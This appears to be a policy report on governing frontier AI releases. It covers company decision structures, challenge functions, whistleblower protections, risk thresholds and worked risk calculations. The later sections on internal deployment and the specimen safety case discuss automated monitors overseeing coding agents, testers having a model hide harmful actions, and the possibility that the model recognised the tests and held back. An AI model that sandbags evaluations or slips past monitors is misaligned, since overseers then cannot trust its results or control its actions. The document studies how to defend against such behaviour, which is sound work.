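| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The experts who draft and review the risk report | The decision, the report and internal feedback, after approval; in some cases the board must approve |
| OpenAI | "OpenAI Leadership" | The Safety Advisory Group, by leadership; leadership, by a board committee that can delay a release | The board committee oversees these decisions and major releases |
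| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum for releases; an "appropriate governance function" for residual risk | Not specified | No stated duty to report each release; governance bodies review changes to the framework |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, or in one passage either that officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The Director, by the Chief AI Officer | General oversight of product and regulatory compliance; no stated duty to report each release |

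Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto, because the officer and the chief executive make the decision together. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. It also ties the duty to inform the board to risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each release, so directors could learn about a decision after the model is in use.

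When Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, with other companies' models as the baseline, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The Trust is a body set up to hold the company to its mission. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats this approval as an extra commitment for special cases. The requirement is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the marginal argument tempting. However, it applies only when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't assign anyone to judge whether it does.

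OpenAI's board committee has the clearest power to stop a release, but the company's European arrangements are less clear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes an American company responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator should ask whether those directors could keep a model out of Europe if the American leadership wanted to release it there.

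At Google, a council that includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board advises on the long-term risks of advanced AI but doesn't approve releases. Once a model reaches one of the thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework, a governance function must accept the residual risk before any external deployment or high-risk internal deployment. This is a good rule, but the framework doesn't name the function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the one-paragraph section on governance thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google may well have detailed private rules, but an employee or regulator can't tell from the public text whether the right people approved a model.

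Microsoft's 2025 framework gave responsibility to Microsoft's Executive Officers, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking, before release, whether teams have dealt with the risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the deployment decision separately from oversight and reporting channels.

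### One officer or a committee

A single named officer can act quickly, and everyone knows afterwards who made the decision. That person also has a strong reason to read the evidence carefully. But one person can be ill, wrong, or afraid of the chief executive, and no one is an expert in biology, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI systems all at once.

A committee brings in more expertise and is harder to intimidate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, is made up of company leaders from different functions. But committee members can avoid responsibility by blaming each other. They may also represent departments that want the launch, in which case broad membership produces a majority for going ahead.

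It is better for a committee to advise and an officer to decide. The committee should record who disagreed and why, and the officer should explain in writing any decision to reject its recommendation. The officer also needs a deputy with the same powers, so that someone can still order a stop when the officer is away.

### Advice or veto

There are serious arguments for giving the challenge function only an advisory role. Its staff see the dangers of a release more clearly than the benefits, and a delay can itself do harm, for example by holding back a model that finds security flaws before attackers do. Advisers who can't block a decision also have to persuade people with good evidence. Giving reviewers a veto also gives executives more reason to appoint reviewers who won't use it.

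Executives are most likely to reject advice when following it would be expensive, which is when the advice matters most. A standard could solve much of this problem with a temporary veto. The head of the challenge function could block a release by setting out the objection in writing, and the board committee would have, say, 14 days to rule on it. The model would stay unreleased until the committee ruled.

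This gives the final decision to people who can weigh the benefits, but stops the executives from dismissing an objection by themselves. A mistaken objection causes a two-week delay. That seems small when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it would be too long for every minor update, so the veto should apply only to severe risks. The arrangement depends on a board committee that is willing to disagree with management.

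### A safety function inside research or apart from it

A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows why it matters where a company places its safety staff. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

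Safety staff who work inside research teams see problems early, understand how the model works, and can change it while changes are still easy. TNW notes that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But specialists spread across several teams may each see only part of the risk, and they work beside people whose success depends on shipping the product.

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. So the company could still hold a model back after the reported change. But this is weak evidence that the new structure works, because OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision or whether the old team's work led to it.

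The three lines model suggests placing safety researchers both inside and outside the teams that build AI models. Most should work with those teams, and a smaller group should stay outside to challenge them. The smaller group needs enough technical skill to rerun important tests, and its head should not report to the head of research. A company with very few specialists may have to borrow some from an external evaluator for this group.

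### A board committee in a company controlled by its founder

An independent board committee works best when its members can refuse the chief executive without losing their seats. At Meta, founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. Gomez and colleagues report a similar worry that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

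A committee is still worth having in such a company. Directors have legal duties of their own, and management has to put its case to them in writing. If a director resigns over a release, outsiders learn that something is wrong. But a standard shouldn't treat the committee as having real power to stop the company unless the founder has given up some control over it. The company could, for example, agree to tell its regulator within a day if it removes a member of the committee or overrules one of its decisions.

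Some companies have also placed part of the oversight outside the usual line from shareholders to directors. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to the announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the company needs its approval to choose the reviewers, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). These powers are useful, but the trust ordinarily still learns of a decision only after the executives have made it.

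The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when making decisions about safety and security. Such a duty is harder for a company to drop than a policy it wrote itself. But it is also hard to enforce, because a director can nearly always argue that releasing a model serves a mission as broad as making advanced AI benefit all of humanity.

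### Raising concerns without retaliation

Formal reviews depend on what teams choose to report, so staff need a way to raise concerns without going through their own managers. California's SB 53 sets a legal minimum by barring frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a danger, and from using contracts or policies to prevent those disclosures. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague covered by the law who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

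Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that their disclosure contributed to how the company treated them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated them the same way without the disclosure.

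The law's main gap is its definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees that someone has altered a test result might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law may help an employee who reports a crime or a breach of regulations, but it is poorly suited to reports of a danger that involves no violation.

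Anthropic's policy is broader. Any member of staff can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously or by name, and the company must investigate promptly and document what it finds. The board gets quarterly updates, including on reports that the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (which bar people from criticising a company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which helps those who have seen something odd but aren't sure it breaks a rule.

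Anthropic also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. A channel for raising concerns works much better when staff can compare what the company tells its board with what they see at work.

Meta has a whistleblower policy and is developing a further protocol for breaches of its AI framework. The protocol will allow anonymous reports and protect people who make them in good faith. Every report will go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the company's internal governance team. If an employee reports that the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous model, that officer will therefore receive the report. SB 53's rule on accused officers covers the quarterly sharing of reports, and a standard should apply the same principle from the moment a report arrives.

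A standard should protect everyone who works on the models, including contractors and former staff, and let them report directly to a named government body. Companies may reasonably worry that this will spread sensitive details about weapons or security, so the body should have cleared staff and a secure way to receive reports. Anonymity protects people less in small teams. If only three people saw a test result, the company can easily guess who reported it, so the ban on retaliation matters more.

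### Signs that a role exists only on paper

An assessor can learn a good deal from pay terms, calendars and emails that an organisation chart won't show. The following signs should prompt further questions:

- A reviewer's bonus depends on the launch date. Many staff at AI companies also hold shares that gain value from a successful launch, which is hard to avoid, but the company can at least remove targets tied to a date.
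- The company announces a release, or promises it to a customer, before the reviewers have met.
- The challenge function has never delayed or changed anything. Its teams may simply be fixing problems early, so the assessor should ask for drafts and for examples of tests that reviewers sent back.
- The person with the power to suspend a model has never practised doing it, or would need an engineer from the product team to do it for them.
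- The head of the challenge function also runs a product, or the post has been empty for months.
- Safety testers get whatever computing power is left after the researchers have taken theirs.
- Nobody can name the members of the body that accepted the residual risk of the latest model.
- The complaints channel has received no reports in a year, and employees chosen at random don't know how to use it.
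- The board committee's minutes show that members received a one-page summary on the day of the launch and asked no questions.

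## Setting risk criteria and reviewing each decision

An officer with the power to stop a release needs a rule for when to use that power, and the company should fix the rule before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise the people who want to launch can read the results and then argue that that level of danger was always acceptable. The review can follow the ISO process, in which the company defines the scope, identifies the risks, sets the criteria, analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, chooses safeguards, judges the residual risk and decides. The steps from analysis to residual risk repeat until the risk meets the criteria or the company gives up. ISO 31000 puts setting the criteria before identifying the risks, which makes little difference as long as both come before the analysis.

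*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unsolved problems at every stage of this process. Some exist because experts disagree about the science, some because frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and some because companies don't do what experts already recommend. A standard can fix the last kind by requiring companies to follow the recommendations. Where the science is unsettled, it can only require them to give their reasons and state what they don't know.

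### Defining the scope and finding the risks

The scope should describe the whole system that people will use. A model that answers questions in a chat window is much less dangerous than the same model with web access, a code tool and permission to work alone for days. *Open Problems* finds that company frameworks cover what a model can do more thoroughly than how its setup changes the danger. An approval for the chat product should therefore not extend to the version that works alone.

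The scope also has to include foreseeable misuse. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, but a standard can require them to. It is harder to say where a developer's responsibility ends when other companies build on its model, because there is no standard way to record who depends on whom. One workable rule is that the review covers everything the developer hosts, plus any change a customer could make cheaply.

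The Frontier Model Forum suggests four tests for deciding which risks deserve this treatment. The model must add to the danger from existing tools, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to that harm, and the harm must be sudden or irreversible. Forum members' frameworks all cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an American advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, adds large-scale manipulation and treats automated AI research as a separate risk. The four tests keep the list short but exclude harms that build up slowly, so reviewers should record which risks they left out and why.

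To find risks, reviewers can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen in a city, and work back to what the attackers would need. They can also start with one of the model's abilities and ask what harm it might lead to. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches.

Older industries have more structured methods. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a system part by part with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For an AI model, they might ask what happens if the monitoring team gets no logs, or if an attacker gets more attempts than the testers did. These methods suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, so they will miss some of what a frontier model can do. Public databases of past incidents are also an uneven guide, because they over-represent cases that attracted attention.

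### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold directly limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

A capability threshold, by contrast, depends only on what a model can do. Anthropic has one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The threshold doesn't depend on how many such people would try or how often they would succeed.

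Most company frameworks use two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company asks whether safeguards have made it safe enough to deploy or train further. This second test is loosely worded. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. The companies therefore judge residual risk without stating a level to compare it with.

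There are good reasons to rely on capabilities. A company can test a model's capabilities before release, while the chance of an attack depends on people it can't observe. Capabilities also usually appear before harm does, which gives the company time to build safeguards.

The loss is greatest when the company has to choose those safeguards, because a company that knows only that its model has crossed a threshold can't tell whether it needs to block 99% of attackers or 99.99%. A capability threshold also stays the same when the world changes, for instance when more groups want to use a weapon or when vaccines improve. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not show up in tests of ability.

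A standard should keep capability thresholds as triggers, but require the company to state what level of risk each threshold represents and to estimate the risk once a model crosses it. The estimate should be a range with reasons, since a single figure would look more precise than it is. The EU Code accepts estimates expressed as scores, grids of likelihood against severity, or probability distributions.

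The company also has to state the baseline against which it measures the risk its model adds. Developers' baselines include human experts, an earlier state of the world, their own last model and their rivals' models. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual build-up of risk that comes from comparing each model with its rivals, though the Forum warns that it could hold back a careful developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. European transport rules can require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but accident statistics make that comparison much easier for trains than for AI models. A baseline fixed at a particular date is the safer choice. Anthropic's 2024 policy, reproduced in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, used one when it compared what attackers could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with online resources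 from 2023.

### From test results to residual risk

A test can mislead even when testers have the right tools and enough computing power. They may give the model fewer attempts than its users will, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change the score. Even an accurate result measures only ability, so to estimate risk, analysts also need to model how harm would happen.

*Open Problems* describes one promising method, which researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyber risk. Analysts choose representative attacks and break each into steps. They estimate how often attackers would complete each step without AI, use test scores and expert judgement to estimate how much AI helps, and combine these estimates. The result will be rough, but the exercise shows which step matters most, and therefore where better evidence could change the decision.

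A company should include a safety margin when it compares a model's risk with the criteria. The EU Code requires a margin that allows for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and the failure of safeguards, but companies often leave it out. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a company might aim for 1 in a million, so that a moderate mistake doesn't put the risk over the limit.

Safety standards rank safeguards by how dependable they are, with designing the danger out first, adding guards second, and giving warnings last. For an AI model, leaving dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to safe design. Filters and trained refusals are guards, and a usage policy is a warning. The ranking doesn't fit AI perfectly, because filtering training data seems to work for complex scientific knowledge but less well for simple tendencies such as toxic language. Attackers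 can often bring back knowledge that a trained model was made to "unlearn". In one public competition, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. For each safeguard, reviewers should ask who tried to break it, for how long, and with what access.

There is no settled way to combine several residual risks into one judgement. Some established methods let an organisation accept one risk because it has reduced another by at least as much. A frontier standard shouldn't allow this for severe risks, because a company could then excuse a higher chance of a pandemic by pointing to fewer cyberattacks. Each severe risk should have to meet its own limit. The total should also have a limit, because three independent risks that each just meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 add up to about 3 in 100,000.

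A company should weigh benefits only at the final decision, to choose between options that already meet the risk criteria. Cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and the public bears harms that are hard to value in money. The company doing the analysis is also likely to overestimate the benefits, because it gets the revenue. This strict rule will sometimes delay a useful model, which is a real drawback.

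### Four points of review

Because a model can cause harm before its release, a standard should require four reviews, each ending in one of four outcomes. **Proceed** means going ahead as planned. **Strengthen** means waiting for better safeguards and then repeating the review. **Restrict** means going ahead with fewer users, tools or permissions. **Stop** means ending the run or blocking all access to the model.

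| Review | Evidence needed | Strengthen or restrict | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Forecast of abilities from smaller models; security plan; date by which safeguards will be ready | Delay the run; train a smaller model; remove hazardous data | The company expects a dangerous ability and has no credible plan to contain it |
| During training | Tests of saved versions at fixed intervals; security logs; reports of odd behaviour | Pause and improve security; bar staff from using saved versions | The model crosses a threshold and the company can't secure it |
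| Before internal deployment | Tests with the tools and permissions staff will give it; proof that monitoring works; estimate of its effect on the pace of research | Limit it to a small group; remove write access; keep it off work on later models | Staff can't reliably detect harmful actions or shut the model down |
| Before release | Tests with and without safeguards; attacks by outsiders; estimate of residual risk; plan for monitoring | Improve filters; offer it only to vetted users; withhold some features | Residual risk stays above the criterion under every option |

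The review before training has the weakest evidence, because the model doesn't exist yet, but changing plans is cheapest then. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company said the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. So a leading developer can delay at three of these four points, at least when its management wants to.

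If evidence is missing at any review, "proceed" should not be an option. ARI also suggests that a developer should halt development or deployment while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. Such a halt would need a time limit and a final ruling, as with the challenge function's temporary veto.

An approval should also lapse when the system changes. New tools, further training or a newly discovered way around the filters can invalidate the earlier judgement. A company that updates its models every week can't repeat the full review each time, but it can run a short check on whether the update could raise any severe risk, and do the full review if the answer is yes or unclear.

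### A worked release decision

All the numbers in this example are invented, and they carry no information about the real risk. Suppose a model has crossed its developer's capability threshold for biological weapons. The company's criterion is that a release may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event, here an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that:

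- 200 capable individuals or groups will attempt such an attack in a year;
- 10% of them, or 20, will use this model;
- without safeguards, the model adds 0.1 percentage points to each one's chance of success.

The expected number of additional attacks is 200 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. (When this number is so small, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one attack.) That is 2,000 times the limit, so the safeguards must block at least 99.95% of attackers, or all but one in 2,000.

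The company's safeguards block 99%. This leaves 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. That is 20 times the limit, so the model fails the review.

Any of the three estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Because they multiply together, it doesn't matter which.

| | Risk if safeguards block 99% | Risk if they block 99.95% | Blocking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates are right | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% |
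| One estimate is ten times too low | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% |
| One estimate is ten times too high | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% |

With the present safeguards, the model fails in all three rows. Even a tenfold correction to the number of attackers in the company's favour wouldn't change the answer, so the committee shouldn't spend weeks arguing over that number. The committee should choose "strengthen" or "restrict".

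Suppose the engineers then reach 99.95%. The model now exactly meets the limit, so if one estimate is ten times too low, the true risk is ten times the limit. The committee should ask for a further safeguard, such as offering the model's advanced biology features only to vetted users. If this cut the share of attackers using the model from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to 1 in a million, and one estimate could be ten times too low without the true risk exceeding the limit. But an attacker clever enough to get through the vetting may also be better than average at getting past the filters, so the committee shouldn't assume that the two safeguards fail independently.

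It should also check whether "blocks 99.95%" refers to requests or attackers. The calculation should use the share of attackers who fail after all their attempts. If the filters instead stop 99.95% of requests, and an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, about 5% of attackers will get through, and the risk rises to roughly 1 in 1,000.

That share is very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 2,000 attackers get through, testers would need to see about 6,000 independent simulated attackers all fail. No company is likely to find that many skilled people. A company could instead test two layers separately. If a filter stops 98% of attackers and account monitoring catches 97.5% of the rest, together they block 99.95%. Testers could support the filter's figure with about 150 trials in which no attacker succeeds, and the monitoring figure with about 120. But this again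 assumes that the layers fail independently.

So a numerical criterion can require more certainty than testing can provide, which is a serious objection to using one. The calculation is still worth doing. With only a capability threshold, the committee would have known that the model needed safeguards but might have thought 99% was enough. The calculation shows that the safeguards are far too weak and which assumptions the committee is relying on. The committee can then look for better evidence on those assumptions, perhaps by asking a government about the number of attackers or running a trial to measure how much the model helps novices.

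The limit also applies to each model separately. If 30 models each just met it and their risks added up, the total risk would be about 1 in 3,300 a year. A government that cares about the total would have to set a lower limit for each model.

### Internal deployment and automated research

Models that speed up AI research should have a separate trigger for review, because faster progress leaves less time for every other review. Anthropic's policy sets such a threshold, which a company meets if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly in part because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further.

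Doubling here means that the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

The policy counts the threshold as met if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" this doubling. In November 2026 the difference between the two verbs became important:

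- **5 November:** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried the statement).
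- **9 November:** In the document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.
- **10 November:** In a securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

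In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. That is right, but it leaves the company's duties unclear. Under the policy, Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses this threshold. Read literally, the policy could let the company meet the threshold based on what it expects, without any current model triggering the review. Anthropic may well interpret its duties more broadly, but a regulator enforcing the same text would have to argue over what it requires.

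A standard must therefore say whether an observed or an expected change in pace counts. Outsiders can check an observed change, but measuring it takes months of results from several models. If the pace has doubled, six months of waiting for proof allows what would normally be a year's progress. A forecast gives earlier warning, but a company can skew it, for example by predicting slow progress to avoid a duty or fast progress to impress investors.

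The best solution is to use both and attach different duties to them. An expected doubling should trigger preparation, such as better security, stronger monitoring and an outside review. An observed doubling should also trigger limits on using the newest models for research. The standard then has to define each term:

- For **expectation**, named staff could make a written forecast every quarter, and the duties would begin if they put the chance of a doubling within six months above, say, 50%.
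- For **observation**, the standard should name the measure, the period and the treatment of uncertainty. METR's central estimate of 1.9 falls just short of a doubling, but its interval includes one. If the burden is on the company to rule out a doubling, those figures would count as crossing the threshold, assuming that METR's baseline matches the policy's. This is the more cautious rule, and it will cause some false alarms.

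Anthropic's 2024 policy already used the phrase "observed or projected", so the ambiguity is at least two years old.

A standard could also use more direct signs of automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about 1 in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

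So people saw roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. ARI proposes to test whether human oversight is meaningful partly by asking whether supervisors can assess the volume of output they face. By that test, oversight at this scale depends almost entirely on the automated monitors. The monitors may work well, but the review before internal deployment should treat them as safeguards and try to defeat them.

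ARI would also have developers file confidential quarterly reports with measures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of that research's output that people examine. These measures would be harder to manipulate than staff's estimates of their own productivity. Developers would have four business days to report a major change.

When a review happens matters as much as what triggers it. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. By then the model may have been doing research for weeks. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a better safeguard, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.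 He recommended 60 to 90 days. The length matters less than whether staff test the model during the wait and can extend the wait if they find a problem.

### Exceptions, deadlines and pressure from competitors

Some exceptions are reasonable. An update that closes a dangerous gap in a model's filters shouldn't have to wait for a full release review, and a few trusted defenders might need early access to a model that finds security flaws. A standard should allow such exceptions if a named person approves each one in writing, it expires on a fixed date, and the full review follows. No exception should override a decision to stop. If a company grants itself an exception every month, an assessor should ask whether the rule is unworkable or the company is avoiding it.

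Deadlines can make a company safer if they apply to safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of such policies in 2023, describes their original purpose as a "forcing function". If a company can't train a more capable model until a safeguard is ready, everyone who wants the model has a reason to get the safeguard built. This only works if missing the deadline stops the training. A launch date announced before the release review is over creates the opposite incentive. The reviewers also need a deadline, or a cautious committee could delay a decision indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests.

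Competition puts the most strain on these rules. Anthropic's earlier policy, as GovAI describes it, set the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will be unable to do safety research. The policy now calls for a "strong argument" that risks are low, and treats its more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

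In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company that can judge its own arguments and change its policy at any time is asking to be trusted. He sees the policy as more a plan than a set of commitments. His criticism is largely fair, but the policy still commits the company to regular risk reports, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run even though no incident forced it to.

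Although the argument from competition could be correct in a particular case, every developer can make it, and each one that goes ahead gives the others another reason to do the same. Companies also know little about their rivals. Anthropic promises to delay as long as necessary if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence will be rare, since the most advanced models may spend months inside a company before outsiders hear of them. METR found that much of Anthropic's own acceleration came from unreleased models.

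A standard can at least keep competition from affecting the risk estimate. A rival's recklessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to help an attacker, so it should not change the criterion or the calculation. If the company wants to release a model that fails the criterion, it should have to ask for an exception, state the full risk, give its evidence about rivals, and notify the regulator before release.

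Whether to allow that exception depends on who has to follow the standard. Developers might refuse to sign a voluntary text without it. The exception would be much harder to justify in a law that applies to all the main competitors, because the law would stop the others too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation of this kind, including risk assessments and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

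## What to record and what to publish

Nobody can hold a company to its risk criteria, or to an exception it granted itself, unless someone wrote them down at the time. If a standard requires only "appropriate documentation", companies will produce whatever is convenient. The standard should instead name each document and specify who writes it, who reads it and when it is due.

### Eight documents

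| Document | Author | Main readers | Timing | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Executive who owns the risk | Public, staff, regulator | Before the first covered model; review every year | Risks, criteria, thresholds, safeguards, who decides |
| Evaluation log | Testers | Challenge function, auditors | During each test | Exact version, tools, number of attempts, every result |
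| Safety case | Team that wants approval | Review committee, challenge function | Before each review of a model past a capability threshold | Claims, evidence, assumptions, known weaknesses |
| Decision record | Committee secretary | Board committee, auditors, regulator | Within two working days of the decision | Decision, criterion, evidence, objections, reasons |
| System card | Testing and safeguards teams | Users, researchers, public | No later than the first outside access | Version, tests, results, safeguards, limits of the tests |
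| Risk report | Executive who owns the risk | Board, staff, public | Every three to six months | Risks of all models in use, including unreleased ones |
| Register of changes | Staff who run the models and the framework | Reviewers, auditors | When each change takes effect | Old and new version, reason, approver, whether a review followed |
| Confidential filings | Executive who owns the risk | Regulator or AI safety institute | Every quarter and before each release | Full text of redacted documents; internal models |

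The evaluation log and the decision record matter most, because the other documents draw on them and nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. The log has to include abandoned and failed tests, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a reassuring score came from the first attempt or a later one.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has another check worth copying. Signatories give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads them may notice that the model misunderstood the task, which the score alone would not show.

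A system card describes one model on the day of its release. A risk report covers everything the company is running, including unreleased models. The register of changes shows which version of the model and of the framework each card or report refers to.

Drafters can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the EU Code, with additions from SB 53 and existing company policies. A guide for company lawyers published on Mondaq recommends making one executive responsible for the accuracy of all reporting under SB 53. That is sensible, as long as the executive can't edit the testers' log.

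### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company has to explain each step from the evidence to that conclusion, so readers don't have to guess why a score should be reassuring, as they would with test results alone.

In this invented example, a company wants 300 of its engineers to use a new model that writes code and works alone for hours.

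- **Top claim:** With the present monitoring, this use of the model meets the company's risk criterion for internal deployment.
- **Supporting claim 1:** The monitor stops nearly all harmful actions. *Evidence:* testers told the model to hide one harmful action in each of 400 ordinary tasks, and the monitor blocked 396 of them.
- **Supporting claim 2:** An action that the monitor misses can't do severe damage. *Evidence:* the model works in a sealed workspace without access to model weights or customer systems. A security team spent two weeks trying to break out of it and failed.

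A reviewer should object that the code doesn't stay in the workspace. Engineers will copy it into other systems, where a hidden flaw could do damage weeks later. The security team didn't test that route, so its test doesn't support the second claim as worded. The company needs a third claim, that its code reviewers would catch such flaws. It could test this by planting flaws in the code and counting how many the reviewers find.

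The first claim has a weakness too. The model may have recognised the tests and held back, in which case the monitor's true success rate is below 99%. Testers can look for signs of this, but they can't yet rule it out.

Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer point to the step that fails. But the people who write a safety case usually want approval, and defending the claims they thought of is easier than searching for the ones they missed. The challenge function should therefore write the strongest argument against the top claim.

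The authors should also list the conditions under which their argument would no longer hold. The EU Code already requires signatories to justify in detail why they accept a model's risks, including the safety margins, and to name the foreseeable conditions that would undermine that justification. If one of those conditions arises, the signatory must update its report. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to document both the justification and the conditions.

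A full safety case takes a lot of work, so a standard should require one only for models that have crossed a capability threshold. For a weaker model, a page explaining why it hasn't crossed a threshold should be enough.

### A specimen decision record

The specimen continues the invented biological weapons example from the point where the safeguards block 99.95% of attackers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
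| Decision | Restrict. Public release without the advanced biology features; vetted users may have them. |
| System | Build 4.0.17, with web search and a code tool. The approval does not cover control of laboratory equipment. |
| Criterion | The release may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Framework version 2.3, in force since 3 February, before testing began. |
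| Estimate | 1 in 1,000,000. Assumes 200 attempts a year, 1% of them with this model, 0.1 percentage points of added success, and 99.95% of attackers blocked. |
| Evidence | Log 112: trial with novices, build 4.0.15. Log 118: filter stops 98% of attackers, build 4.0.17. Log 121: account monitoring catches 97.5% of the rest, build 4.0.17. |
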